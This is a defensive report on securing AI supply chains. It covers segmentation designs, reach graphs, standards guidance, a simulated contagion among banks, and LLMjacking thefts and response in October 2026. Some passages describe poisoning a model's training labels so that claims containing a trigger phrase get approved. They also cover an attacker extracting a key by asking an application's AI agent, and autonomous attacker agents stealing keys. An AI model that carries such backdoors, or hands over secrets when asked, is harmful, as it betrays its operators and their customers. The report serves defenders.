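Companies have divided their networks for decades, usually into a few large segments. CISA's *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust Part One* (2025) gives the example of a company that keeps all its data centre servers in one segment. An intruder on any employee's laptop may then be able to contact every server. Under microsegmentation, each server can contact only the ones it needs for its work.

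The company can enforce such rules in a firewall, on each computer, in the software that runs its containers or virtual machines, or in its cloud host's settings. A firewall can protect old equipment that won't run extra software, and a program on a laptop still enforces the rules when the employee takes the laptop home. CISA expects most organisations to need a combination of these methods.

Separate networks do little to limit what an intruder can reach with a vendor's token for a cloud service. The intruder in the Drift case did not have to enter Cloudflare's network, because the chatbot's token worked on Salesforce's servers. To limit this kind of access, the company has to separate identities, starting with least privilege, which means giving each identity only the permissions its task requires. A vendor that does two jobs should have two accounts, so that the company can cancel one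 account without stopping the other job. Administrators also need separate accounts for ordinary work, because malware such as NotPetya collects the credentials of anyone who has logged in to an infected machine.

Separating data limits what an intruder can reach with a valid login. Uber's separate environment for Fireworks kept the intruder out of Uber's other systems, and at Vercel the intruder apparently could not read the variables that customers had marked sensitive.

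A build system should be segmented too, because it can publish software under the company's name. Testing, scanning and publishing should run on separate machines, and only the publishing machine should hold the publishing credentials. LiteLLM began to separate these steps only after the March attack.

Tenant isolation is mostly the vendor's job. A customer can ask for its own virtual machines or cloud account, and may have to pay more.

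### A design for a company that trains its own model

Suppose an insurer trains a model to read claim forms. An outside contractor labels scanned forms, and the insurer's engineers use hundreds of open-source packages. The insurer divides its systems into five zones. The vendor zone contains the labelling tool and the forms the contractor is working on. Researchers write code and train models in the development zone. The build zone tests and assembles software, the weight storage zone holds the finished models, and the production zone runs the approved model for the claims department.

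The insurer then blocks all traffic between zones except for five flows.

| From | To | What may pass | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor zone | Development | Labelled forms | Development fetches and scans them; the contractor cannot send anything |
| Development | Build | Source code | A second engineer has reviewed it |
| Development | Weight storage | New model versions | Development can add a version but cannot replace or delete one |
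| Build | Production | Signed software | The build zone has no access to claims |
| Weight storage | Production | One approved model version | Two people have approved it, and its checksum matches |

Which side opens the connection affects how much a compromised vendor can reach. Because development fetches the labelled forms, the contractor needs no account there, and the firewall can refuse every connection that starts in the vendor zone. Similarly, if the insurer keeps its own store of packages that are at least three days old, machines in development and build can install from that store without contacting the public registries.

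The insurer also has to control traffic that leaves its network. Production needs to respond to requests from the claims department but has no reason to contact an unknown address abroad. A list of permitted addresses would have stopped the SolarWinds back door from reaching its operators. Such a list gives less protection if it includes a large cloud storage service, because an intruder can rent an account on the same service and send the data there.

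Limiting the speed of outgoing traffic gives the insurer time to notice the theft of a large model. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 140 gigabytes. At one megabyte per second, an intruder would need about 39 hours to copy it, while production could still send a couple of hundred pages of text every second. But an intruder could copy a 100-megabyte LoRA adapter in under two minutes and a key in a fraction of a second, so the limit does almost nothing to protect credentials.

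Some vendors need real data. A contractor can't label a form without seeing it, but doesn't always need the whole form. The insurer can cut up the scans so that one person sees only the date of an accident and another sees only the description of the damage. It can also have the contractor work inside the vendor zone instead of sending copies, and delete each batch once the labels are back. Invented forms are good enough for testing whether a connection works. None of this removes the risk, because somebody still has to read the handwritten descriptions, which may name people.

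Researchers reasonably complain about such a design because they like to load a new model on their own machines an hour after it appears, and they may need dozens of packages in a week. If every step needs approval, some will keep a copy of the weights somewhere more convenient, which is worse than having no rule. The insurer can reduce the friction by applying the strictest rules only to the few things that would be hard to replace or take back. Work on public models and invented data can happen in a looser zone with no route to weight storage, and researchers can test a protected model through an interface that returns only its answers.

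### Calculating what an intruder can reach

A company can work out its exposure by drawing a directed graph, with a node for each system and an arrow from A to B wherever somebody who controls A can get into B. The blast radius of a system is every node that can be reached from it by following arrows. To find it, the company starts at the compromised system, marks every node its arrows lead to, and follows the arrows from those nodes until it finds no new ones.

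Before the insurer divided its systems, it had eight of them, counting the contractor's.

| From | To | Why the access works |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor | Form store | An account for labelling forms |
| Contractor | Ticket system | An account for asking questions |
| Form store | Research server | Somebody left a file with the server's password among the forms |
| Ticket system | Build server | An engineer once pasted a build key into a ticket |
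| Research server | Form store | Training reads the forms |
| Research server | Weight store | Researchers save finished models there |
| Research server | Build server | Researchers can start builds |
| Build server | Weight store | The build packages the weights with the software |
| Build server | Production server | The build installs new versions |
| Production server | Claims database | The model reads claims |

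An intruder who takes over the contractor's systems can log in to the form store and the ticket system. The password and the key found there open the research server and the build server. From those servers the intruder can reach the weight store and the production server, and from the production server, the claims database. The intruder can therefore reach all seven of the insurer's systems, although the insurer gave the contractor access to only two.

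Suppose the insurer changes the password in the form store. This puts only the research server out of reach, because the key in the ticket still gives access to the build server and everything beyond it. Cancelling only that key would achieve nothing, since the intruder could still get to the build server through the research server. Doing both reduces the number of systems within reach from seven to two. The contractor keeps the same permissions, and its staff can carry on working.

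The two changes don't help if the attack starts somewhere else. A malicious package on the research server can still reach five systems: the form store, the weight store, the build server, the production server and the claims database. In the new design, the build zone accepts only reviewed source code and researchers can't start builds themselves, so the package would be able to reach only the form store and the weight store. The calculation is therefore worth repeating for every system that runs a vendor's code or where a vendor has an account.

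The main weakness of the method is that it misses any arrow nobody knows about. The two that mattered most here came from a forgotten file and an old ticket, and neither would appear on an architect's diagram. Cursor and Cloudflare also had credentials in their stored records that they evidently didn't know about. The count would be of little use until the insurer had searched its files for credentials. It also gives every system equal weight, although losing the claims database is much worse than losing the ticket system. Nor does it distinguish read permission from write permission.

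### Boundaries that fail together

Companies often describe their defences by the number of layers, but this is misleading if the same mistake can open several of them. Suppose an intruder has to get past three boundaries and has a probability of 0.2 of passing each. If the boundaries are independent, so that passing one makes the next no easier, the probability of passing all three is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008,

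or one in 125. If one credential opens all three, an intruder who has it passes them all and an intruder who doesn't is stopped at the first. The probability is then 0.2, or one in five, which is 25 times as high.

Most real systems fall between these two cases. In general, the probability of passing every boundary is the probability of passing the first, times the probability of passing the second after passing the first, and so on. With three boundaries, if getting through the first raises an intruder's chance at each later one from 0.2 to 0.5, perhaps because the intruder can now read internal documents, the probability of passing all three is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05.

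By the same arithmetic, money is better spent on removing a master credential than on adding another boundary that it opens. If an intruder has a 5% chance of stealing a master credential that opens three otherwise independent boundaries, the overall probability of crossing all three is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008, or about 5.8%. Adding a fourth boundary that the credential also opens would lower this to about 5.2%, while removing the credential would lower it to 0.8%. These probabilities are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones with much precision, but the comparison doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

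The signing key in the SolarWinds attack and the control panel at Code Spaces were master credentials of this kind. To make boundaries independent, a company should use separate administrator accounts for each zone, keep the approval system outside the zones it controls, and avoid buying every layer from one supplier, because a single update could then disable them all.

### Official guidance and the versions in force

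American agencies and many companies base their plans on documents from NIST, the American standards institute. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) says that a system should not trust a request merely because it comes from inside the company's network. The system should check each request for access to a resource and grant permission only for that session. NIST still lists the 2020 edition as its publication on the subject.

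In CISA's description of the check, when a user asks for a file, a gate in front of it passes the request to a decision system. That system checks the user's identity, device and connection against the company's rules. It then signals the gate to open or stay closed, and it can repeat the check while the user is working. The system may admit an employee on a company laptop at eleven in the morning but refuse the same name and password from an unknown device abroad at night.

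Rose and colleagues also discuss outside contractors, including companies that maintain heating and lighting. Their equipment and visiting technicians may need internet access to do their work, and the customer can provide it without exposing its own systems to them. Target's refrigeration contractor needed slightly more access because it submitted bills, but it did not need a route to the tills.

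The gate and the decision system also create new risks. SecurityWeek, reporting on a draft of the NIST document, noted that a company could stop functioning if an operational error made the gate unreachable, and that anyone with valid credentials can still use everything those credentials allow. A second factor at login lowers that risk for people but not for programs.

The main document on suppliers is NIST's *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (2022). The publication list on NIST's *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management* page, updated in November 2026, shows corrections in November 2024 and no new revision since. A comparison table by the Secure Controls Framework reproduces the document's advice that customers should write access rules into their contracts with suppliers, developers and service providers. Such rules can require the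 vendor to use short-lived credentials or report a breach within a day, and the customer can refuse to sign without them, although a contract can't stop an intruder.

NIST's shorter guide to checking suppliers, *NIST Cybersecurity Supply Chain Management* (Boyens, McWhite and Calloway, July 2026), lists five things to examine: foreign ownership or influence, where products come from, how well the supplier can withstand disruption, its basic security practices, and the tiers of suppliers behind it. The last would have been useful for Fireworks' customers to check, because the October intruder came in through Fireworks' own cloud host. These checks help a company choose a vendor and decide how much to share with it. The company still needs to limit the vendor's access, because a vendor that passes the checks can be breached later.

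CISA published version 1.0 of its microsegmentation guidance in July 2025 and promised a technical guide to follow. The guidance recommends segmenting one application or group of systems at a time, in four phases. The organisation picks a candidate, identifies what it depends on, writes the rules, and then tests and deploys them. The rules can first run in a mode that reports violations without blocking them. For example, the insurer might discover that production contacts an old address server every night, and allow that connection before the rules block it and stop the claims department from working.

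Segmentation is slow and expensive. Eight systems have 56 possible connections, counting each direction separately, and a hundred systems have 9,900. Grouping those hundred into five zones leaves 20 connections between zones to decide on. CISA notes that small segments restrict an intruder more but are harder to write rules for and maintain, while large ones are easier to run but need closer monitoring inside. NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026), which illustrates the effort at the top end, organises 152 activities from the American military's zero trust strategy into five phases. A company with thirty employees is better off giving each vendor its own account and blocking unnecessary outgoing traffic, which both cost little.

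Exceptions are harder to control than the initial cost. An engineer might open a connection so that a vendor can repair a fault, and a year later it is still open because nobody remembers what it was for. CISA advises organisations to test their segmentation periodically and update the rules when applications change. It would also help to give every exception an expiry date and an owner, and to repeat the reach calculation whenever somebody requests one. In the insurer's case, a single new connection from the ticket system to the build server would put four more systems within the contractor's reach. *Zero Trust Microsegmentation Guidance* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, similarly describes the aim as reducing unnecessary reachability.

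### RAND's security levels and a laboratory's measures

The NIST and CISA documents cover computer systems in general. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, deals specifically with model weights. It defines five security levels according to which attackers a developer could probably stop in most cases.

| Level | Attackers | Approximate budget for one operation |
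|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy opportunities | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, mainly states | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion |

RAND recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, reducing the number of people who can read them, and hardening the interfaces through which programs use them. It thought that no developer could reach the highest level at the time and that doing so would probably require government help. Because the levels are about theft, a developer could do well on this scale and still have a weak defence against somebody who wants to poison its training data, which doesn't require taking anything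 out.

The groups behind most of the 2026 vendor intrusions appear to have wanted money, which puts them at about the third level or below. A state intelligence service carried out the SolarWinds attack, which belongs at a higher level. A developer that uses ordinary commercial vendors will have difficulty defending against attackers at the upper levels, because an attacker with a large budget can target the weakest vendor.

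When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it published an outline of more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to model weights, limits on outgoing bandwidth, and a rule that employees' computers may run only approved programs. These controls did not have to withstand state programmes that specifically target the company. Outsiders can't tell from the company's own description how well the controls work.

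Requiring two people to approve access to the weights creates an independent boundary, as long as they use different accounts and devices and the second person reads the request. An intruder with one employee's credential then can't read the weights. But the servers that answer customers' questions have to load the weights automatically, often when a machine restarts at night, so nobody can approve each load. An intruder who gets into one of those servers bypasses the approval but is still subject to the limit on outgoing traffic.

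### Evidence from tests and real networks

The evidence for segmentation is weaker than its place in official guidance suggests. CISA describes how three agencies approached it, but doesn't name them or report whether intrusions became rarer or smaller. In 2025 NIST completed a practical guide to zero trust, based on 19 example systems built with products and staff from technology companies. The guide shows that the products can work together, but doesn't measure how much damage they prevent, and the participating companies had an interest in a good result.

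Illumio, a company that sells segmentation software, paid the security testing firm Bishop Fox to stage ransomware attacks on a test network in 2022. According to Illumio, its software and a detection product together stopped the attack within ten minutes, nearly four times as fast as the detection product alone. A speedup is believable, since malware that can't connect to other machines can't spread to them over the network. But the size of the speedup is a less reliable guide to results at a real company, whose network would have years of exceptions and forgotten accounts.

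CISA's red team, which attacks organisations with their permission, ran a more realistic test on a federal agency in early 2023, and CISA published an account the following year. The team used a known flaw in an unpatched web server to take over one group of servers completely, but it could not move from there to the agency's main Windows network because it had no credentials for it. It got into the Windows network separately, with a fraudulent email, and found unsecured administrator credentials there that gave it access to everything else. It then used the agency's trust relationships to enter a partner organisation.

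This was one agency, and nobody ran the same attack on an identical network without the boundary, so the case can't show how much segmentation reduces losses on average. It does support the argument about independence, because a boundary that required a different credential stopped skilled attackers, while inside the Windows network one set of credentials was enough to get past the remaining boundaries. A connection the agency had set up for ordinary business exposed the partner.

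WPP lost little from NotPetya, and the Drift breach did not reach Salesloft's main product. Both cases are further evidence for segmentation. However, companies with well-separated systems may also be more careful in other ways, so the separation may not explain the whole difference.

### A simulated vendor compromise in the banking system

Segmentation inside one company can do little about many companies using the same vendor. *Cyber-Financial Contagion* (Leytes, 2026) simulates what could happen if an intruder compromised an AI vendor that serves many banks. Leytes works at NICE Actimize, which sells banks software for detecting financial crime and so belongs to the kind of market he describes.

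The simulation has 60 vendors and 220 banks, all invented, with 2,476 service connections between vendors and banks and 1,400 debts between banks. Half the vendors serve 32 banks or fewer, but the largest serves 194. The compromise starts at one vendor. At each step, it has a 10% chance of spreading to any vendor that shares a customer with an infected one, and each infected vendor has an 18% chance of recovering. Banks that use an infected vendor gradually become impaired, depending on how much they rely on it. A badly impaired bank causes losses at the banks it owes money to, and a bank fails when those losses use up most of its capital.

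Leytes ran this 150 times, with starting vendors of high, middling and low importance.

| Starting vendor | Vendors infected at the peak | Banks impaired at the peak | Banks failed | Average loss (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High importance | 43 | 128 | 8.1 | 1,612 billion |
| Middling importance | 22 | 71 | 1.4 | 194 billion |
| Low importance | 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The most important vendors caused an average loss 8.3 times as high as the middling ones did, although their importance score was only about 3.1 times as high. The bigger vendors served more of the largest banks, whose failure hurt other banks. Compromising two top vendors at once raised the average loss to about $3 trillion. Compromising ten unimportant vendors impaired only about 27 banks and caused almost no loss, so in this model the concentration of customers matters far more than the number of compromised vendors.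 Doubling the repair time raised the average loss from a single top vendor to $2.3 trillion.

These sums are not forecasts, because Leytes chose the distributions to look plausible and did not fit them to a particular country or vendor. He warns against applying the numbers to real institutions. The simulation also treats an outage, a tampered model and stolen data as the same kind of event, though Uber and Notion kept operating after their data was stolen.

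The spread between vendors is the most doubtful part of the model. Any two vendors that share a bank can infect each other, and the average vendor in this network shares one with 41 of the other 59. An infected vendor stays infected for about five and a half steps, so by the paper's formula it would infect about 23 others (0.10 × 41 ÷ 0.18) if none were infected yet. The infection then predictably takes over most of the network. Leytes acknowledges that real intruders move through shared code and identity systems, and that sharing a customer is not enough.

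The simulation does not test segmentation, and its banks can't disconnect from a vendor the way Uber and Notion did. The formula roughly implies that segmentation would have to cut the probability of spread per step from 10% to about 0.4% for each infected vendor to infect fewer than one other. Banks might well get below that by giving each vendor its own account and data, with no route from one vendor to another, because in most cases an infection would have no usable path. They would still suffer if their own vendor stopped working or gave wrong answers.

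The paper also trains a program to predict which vendors would cause a cascade. Given one vendor that caused a cascade and one that didn't, the program ranks them correctly about 82% of the time, only slightly better than a standard method's 80.5%. The training and test examples come from the same kind of simulation, so this result is weak evidence that a regulator could use the program on real vendors. A simpler and more useful lesson is that a bank that buys fraud screening and credit scoring from two companies may still depend on a single inference provider behind both, and it can find that out by asking the two companies.

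### What still gets through

Segmentation blocks connections that a company doesn't need, so it can't stop an attack that uses a connection the company does need. In the insurer's design, development fetches labelled forms from the vendor zone. An intruder at the contractor could change the labels on a few hundred forms so that the model approves claims containing a certain phrase. Development would fetch and scan the files and find no malware, because changed labels aren't malware. The trained model would pass its tests, two people would approve it, and the insurer would put a poisoned model into production even though every rule had worked correctly.

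In the arrow diagram, the contractor had no access to the research server after the insurer changed the password. But the form store still influenced the server that read it, in the opposite direction to the arrow between them. A company that wants to know who could alter its model therefore needs a separate diagram of where each system gets its data and software, which in this case would still connect the contractor to production.

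A malicious update can also come from a permitted source. When LiteLLM's own pipeline signed and published a malicious version in October 2026, a customer's build zone could have accepted it as an ordinary update. Smith and Ingram recommend testing models from outside in an isolated environment before they go into production, and the same precaution works for software. Such testing catches malware that acts at once but will miss a back door that waits for its trigger. The SolarWinds malware stayed idle for up to two weeks, longer than many companies would test an update. Smith and Ingram also advise limiting how much an AI agent may do by itself, so that a model can't act on a bad answer without a person seeing it.

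Permitted flows can also carry data out. The claims department has to receive the model's answers, so a tampered model could put one customer's details into the answer to a question about another. A limit on outgoing traffic wouldn't prevent this, because the details might add only a few words.

The damage from installing a malicious update depends on where the software runs. A company that had kept the tax software M.E.Doc on a separate network, with no administrator's password on the machine, would probably have lost only that computer to NotPetya and kept operating.

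## Detecting an intrusion and cutting off a vendor: the credential thefts of October 2026

A separate network can contain a malicious update, but it can't stop an intruder from using a copied key that works from any computer on the internet. The owner has to notice the theft and cancel the key. In October 2026, customers of a series of AI developer platforms had to do this, often before anyone could tell them what the intruders had taken.

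Read and McCarthy (2026), in *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms*, listed nine such platforms, which programmers use to build and run AI applications. Both work at Wiz, which kept adding to the list after they published it on 30 October. Infobae puts the later count at 14 or more, from Fireworks AI on 6 October to Blacksmith on 5 November. Some of the increase may come from companies checking their systems more closely after others reported break-ins.

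The companies give different explanations for the intrusions. Fireworks, Zeabur and Lightning AI blame stolen or misused credentials. Railway believes that the intruder gained extra permissions in its build systems, Warp points to a vendor, and OpenCode points to an old system. Wiz found no flaw common to all the intrusions and did not attribute them all to one group.

The intruders' targets were more alike. Read and McCarthy write that all the public reports describe a search for stored environment variables, especially those that give access to AI models. This fits the better-documented cases, but it can't be true of the full list, because several companies that Wiz added later had published no technical details. Fireworks, OpenCode and Warp also reported signs of many AI agents working together. This is weak evidence of a single attacker, since anyone can download software for running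 such agents.

### How a stolen key makes money

Model providers bill a key's owner by the amount of text the model reads and writes, so a victim of LLMjacking pays for the thief's requests. A typical reseller uses stolen keys to forward paying subscribers' requests through a gateway much like LiteLLM's. When an owner cancels a key, the reseller switches to another.

Sysdig named the practice in 2024. Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* reports that Jamie Collier of Google's threat intelligence group said his team saw only a few cases at the start of 2026 and now sees a whole ecosystem. Some criminals specialise in breaking into companies and others in reselling the access. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* describes one reseller, Jet Night, which charges about $60 a month for unlimited use. A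 comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250, so Google thinks Jet Night can profit only by using stolen keys. Jet Night has also announced several outages, probably because victims had cancelled their keys.

Other sellers advertise larger discounts. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, mentions discounts of up to 97% and sellers who promise a free replacement if the provider blocks an account.

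Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on cases that Mandiant handled this year. In some, charges passed $100,000 in a day, more than twice Sysdig's 2024 estimate, and a few victims owed up to $1 million before they shut the intruders out. These are the worst cases among companies that called in Mandiant, so they are a poor guide to what a typical victim loses.

The number of requests is a poor guide to the cost. A supplier of Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls with one victim's keys in under eight hours and ran up a bill of nearly $1 million, or almost $2 a call. Wiz traced two other victims whose keys had leaked from one of the October platforms. Thieves made about 1.7 million successful calls with those two keys. Wiz valued the calls at just over $100,000 at list prices, or roughly six cents each. The price of a call depends on the model and the length of the question and answer,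 so an alarm that counts only requests can miss an expensive theft.

The buyers may want access for training models as well as for cheap chat. OpenCode and CommandCode described their incidents as attempts at distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation requires many answers, which would explain the demand for bulk access. Wiz notes that others have accused Chinese laboratories of distillation, but it does not link any laboratory to these intrusions.

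Thieves also use stolen keys to pay for more theft. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports on a campaign that Amazon observed from 3 October. The attackers' AI agents looked for AI applications exposed to the internet, copied the keys stored in them, tested the keys and added the working ones to a shared pool, which paid for the models the agents ran on. Amazon learned this because the agents sent requests containing their own records to decoy servers. Amazon could not confirm every result in those records, and agents can be wrong about what they have achieved. Amazon suspects, with moderate confidence, several groups linked to China. Nobody has shown that these groups were behind the break-ins at the 14 platforms.

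AI keys are still a small part of what such campaigns collect. TechRadar's *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* covers a theft that the security company CloudSEK dated to between 9 and 19 November. Only 2,989 of the stolen credentials, about one in 18, were for AI services. The thieves took more than twice as many database passwords, which can be used to do a company much more harm than a large bill for AI usage.

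### Half an hour to the first test

Wiz could reconstruct what happened to the two victims it investigated because both keys had a clear history of use from the vendor's servers. Within 30 minutes of the reported theft, somebody sent a single request with each key from a home internet address, as part of a one-minute sweep through keys from several organisations. For the next few days, the same small program made 14 to 120 calls a day on each key, apparently to check that the keys still worked.

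Heavy use of the first key began four days after the test. Somebody first sent one request to each of many models and looked up the account's limits, then made about 800,000 calls in 30 hours, about 90% of which succeeded. The key could be used to send requests to data centres in any region, which spread the load enough that the provider's rate limits blocked only about 6% of the calls. The calls ended when the owner dealt with the key. The second key turned up in what looked like a reseller's pool after seven days, and a single address made 1.7 million calls with it in 13 hours.

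Vendors took between a few hours and nine days to warn customers. Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026) lists times from Northflank's status page, and Global Security Mag (2026) gives the date of the attack on OpenCode.

| Vendor | Start of the count | First warning |
|---|---|---|
| Northflank | Alert from Wiz at 11:43 UTC on 30 October | The same day, to all customers |
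| OpenCode | Attack on 16 October | 17 October, to affected users |
| Fireworks AI, first event | Misuse discovered on 6 October | 9 October, in a public bulletin and to Uber |
| Fireworks AI, second event | Intrusion on 24 October | 2 November, to Notion |

The rows are not strictly comparable. For example, Northflank has not said when the intruder got in, so its count can only start from the alert.

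No vendor could have warned its customers before a test that came within half an hour. But nearly all the cost in Wiz's two cases arose days later, so a customer who was warned within three days and cancelled the key immediately would have avoided most of it. A warning after nine days would have been too late in both cases.

But customers can't count on that delay. Seemant Sehgal, who runs the security company BreachLock, told Global Security Mag that some OpenCode users had four-figure charges before the breach became public. In a May 2026 case, CrowdStrike saw nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. Customers should therefore cancel a key on the first credible warning, without waiting for the vendor to confirm that the intruder took that key, because they lose only an hour's work if the warning is wrong.

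### Why a valid key raises no alarm

A stolen key passes the provider's checks, and the provider bills the calls as ordinary use.

An attacker stole an API key in March from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, and METR took weeks to notice (METR, 2026). One of its researchers had put an application on the public internet, and a fault silently disabled the login. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*, the attacker simply asked the application's AI agent for the key. The attacker then used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR's own researchers often send huge numbers of requests, so the extra usage did not stand out. The developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR did not lose the money, but it also had no growing bill that could have revealed the theft.

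A single request may show nothing wrong, so a defender has to look at the pattern of requests. Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* lists warning signs based on CrowdStrike's research, including sudden increases in usage, unfamiliar regions, unusual models and activity outside working hours. In Wiz's first case, these signs would have appeared at very different times.

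The source of the request would have revealed the theft soonest. The key had only been used from the vendor's servers, so even one call from a home connection was suspicious. A company can use this signal only if each vendor has its own key. If engineers also use the same key on their laptops, calls from home connections are normal.

The type of request changed next. An application that sorts customer emails normally uses one or two models and does not need to try a dozen from different makers or check the account's limits. Google's investigators also found victims whose AI services had been off until the intruders turned them on. A company that does not use a cloud host's models can set an alert for when they are turned on and expect almost no false alarms.

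Call volume was not a useful signal until the fourth day, because a hundred extra calls are hard to notice among the thousands that a busy application makes. Some thieves send tiny test requests to stay below the alert threshold. The hour of day is the weakest of the four signals, because automated jobs often run at night and an online shop's customers may live anywhere.

All these signals are weaker if the intruder works from inside the vendor's systems, as apparently happened to Uber. The customer can still compare how much data the vendor reads with how much work the customer ordered. If a shop sent a translation company 300 product descriptions this week and the company's account opened 40,000, the shop has reason to investigate.

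### One theft and three controls

Suppose a travel agency runs a chatbot on a hosting platform, stores its model key there and normally spends $200 a day on the model. A thief copies the key and tests it half an hour later. After four days, the thief resells the access for 30 hours, which costs the agency $2,000 an hour. Without any limits, the bill is $60,000. The timing follows Wiz's first case, but the dollar amounts are invented.

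A spending cap of $500 a day would stop the thief within 15 minutes each day. Thirty hours can span three calendar days, so the agency would lose at most $1,500. Until somebody replaced the key, the chatbot would also stop working each day once spending reached the cap.

If the agency instead used keys that expire after an hour, the test would succeed but the key would be useless by the fourth day. Even if the thief resold it immediately, it could be used to spend at most $2,000. If the agency restricted the key to the platform's network addresses, the first test from a home connection would fail.

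The last two controls depend on the thief having left the platform. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* describes an attacker who worked from a victim's own cloud systems, so the requests came from legitimate addresses. An intruder who still had access could also collect each new short-lived key as it arrived.

| Control | Loss if the thief uses the copied key elsewhere after four days | Loss if the thief stays inside the platform |
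|---|---|---|
| None | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Cap of $500 a day | At most $1,500 | At most $1,500 |
| Key that expires after an hour | Nothing | Up to $60,000 |
| Network restriction | Nothing | $60,000 |

Of the three, only the cap limits the bill in both situations, but the other two can prevent the loss and keep the chatbot running. An agency that used all three would lose nothing in the first situation and at most $1,500 in the second. Not every provider offers a cap. METR could not set one on its free credits and later added spending alerts where possible.

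A cap also does not protect data that a stolen key can open. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* mentions a case at Cloudflare involving a stolen token with no network restriction or rate limit. The intruder requested copies of databases about 400 times in an hour. Cloudflare did not confirm whether any request succeeded, but a single success could have given the intruder a copy of a database.

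### A response in order

The customer should first revoke the key, or cancel it with the company that issued it. Deleting the copy stored on the compromised platform is not enough, as Fireworks warned its customers, because the issuer will still accept the thief's copy. Revoking the key also stops the customer's own program. If nobody seems to be misusing the key, the customer can create a second one, switch the program over and cancel the first a few minutes later. If charges are already climbing, it is usually better to revoke the key immediately and accept the outage.

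Replacing a credential with a new one, called rotation, can fail in two ways. First, the owner may store the new key on a platform that the intruder can still read. Northflank patched its network at 12:02, 12:50 and 13:05 UTC, so a customer who stored a new key there before the last patch had good reason to change it again. Second, the old key may still work after it has been reported as replaced. Almost five months after the LiteLLM theft, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont said that some of the stolen keys remained valid even though victims had announced a full replacement, according to 24tv.ua's *Понад 2500 жертв і терабайти таємниць*. The owner can check this in seconds by trying the old key and confirming that the service refuses it.

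Next, the company has to find out what the credential gave access to and what the thief did with it. For a simple model key, the provider's usage and billing records may be enough. A gateway needs a much wider search. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* advises reviewing every credential, connection and service that a compromised gateway could reach, including keys held only in the running program's memory. Investigators should copy the logs before anyone wipes a machine. According to TrustList's *Northflank tells every customer to rotate secrets after a breach*, Northflank switched on audit logs for every account after its incident. These will help investigate future incidents, but logs that start after a theft can't show how it happened.

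An intruder may have made another way in by then. Google's investigators found extra accounts, one of them disguised as an internal tool for reducing bills, and METR's attacker added a login key to the researcher's machine. The company also has to read the record of accounts created and deleted, because a list of current accounts won't show those the intruder has already removed. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* quotes Google on an intruder who repeatedly created and deleted short-lived accounts.

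The search should cover software as well. Wiz's *Cloud Threat Highlights* describes thieves who used administrators' tokens to remove the protections on code repositories and insert malicious changes. It also reports that tokens stolen in May were reused weeks later, apparently by different groups.

If anything has changed, the company should rebuild from copies made before the intruder arrived, and that date can be earlier than the date of discovery. Wiz's list gives 4 to 20 October for the incident at Brev, a platform owned by NVIDIA. A Brev customer who restored a backup from 15 October might have restored the intruder's changes too. The company can check restored models and software against checksums stored elsewhere. An old backup also contains old credentials, which the company should replace before putting the backup into service.

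Moving to another provider comes last, unless the old one is still unsafe or has stopped working. Zeabur decided to close because of its incident, so its customers had to leave whether or not they had lost anything. A customer with its own copy of its programs, data and tuned weights can move fairly quickly. One whose only copy is with the vendor must first get the files out and check that nobody has altered them. Moving in a hurry is risky because engineers tend to give the new vendor broad permissions to get everything working quickly. Fourteen platforms reported incidents in about a month, so some customers could have moved from one compromised vendor to another.

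### Notice, evidence and certificates

Data protection law covers only some of these thefts. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a vendor that handles personal data for a customer must tell the customer about a breach of that data without undue delay. The customer generally has 72 hours after learning of the breach to inform the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the thief took only a model key, the theft may involve no personal data and so trigger neither duty, even though the key's owner needs the warning within hours.

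The EU AI Act is even less likely to produce a fast warning about a stolen key. It requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days. Serious incidents are roughly those that cause death or serious harm, disrupt critical infrastructure or violate fundamental rights, so a large bill would not normally qualify. Sharma likewise warns against treating every supply-chain attack as a serious incident under the Act. A July 2026 amendment also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest.

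Sharma's main point is that a deployer, the Act's term for a company that uses an AI system under its own authority, can't rely on the supplier's public statement alone as evidence, because the supplier knows only what happened in its own systems. The deployer's file should also show which of its own systems used the supplier, which credentials it cancelled and when, what its logs contained, and why it decided that the system was safe to keep using. An engineer can record most of this in a few minutes during the response, but may find it very hard to reconstruct a year later.

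A contract can fill some of the gaps in the law. A clause requiring notice within a day can also cover suspected credential thefts, even before the vendor knows whose credentials were taken. The customer can ask for the relevant logs, notice of breaches at the vendor's own suppliers, and help retrieving its files. The contract should also settle who pays for use of a stolen key, since the model provider will usually charge the key's owner. Small customers often have to accept the vendor's standard terms, so they depend more on caps and alerts they can set themselves.

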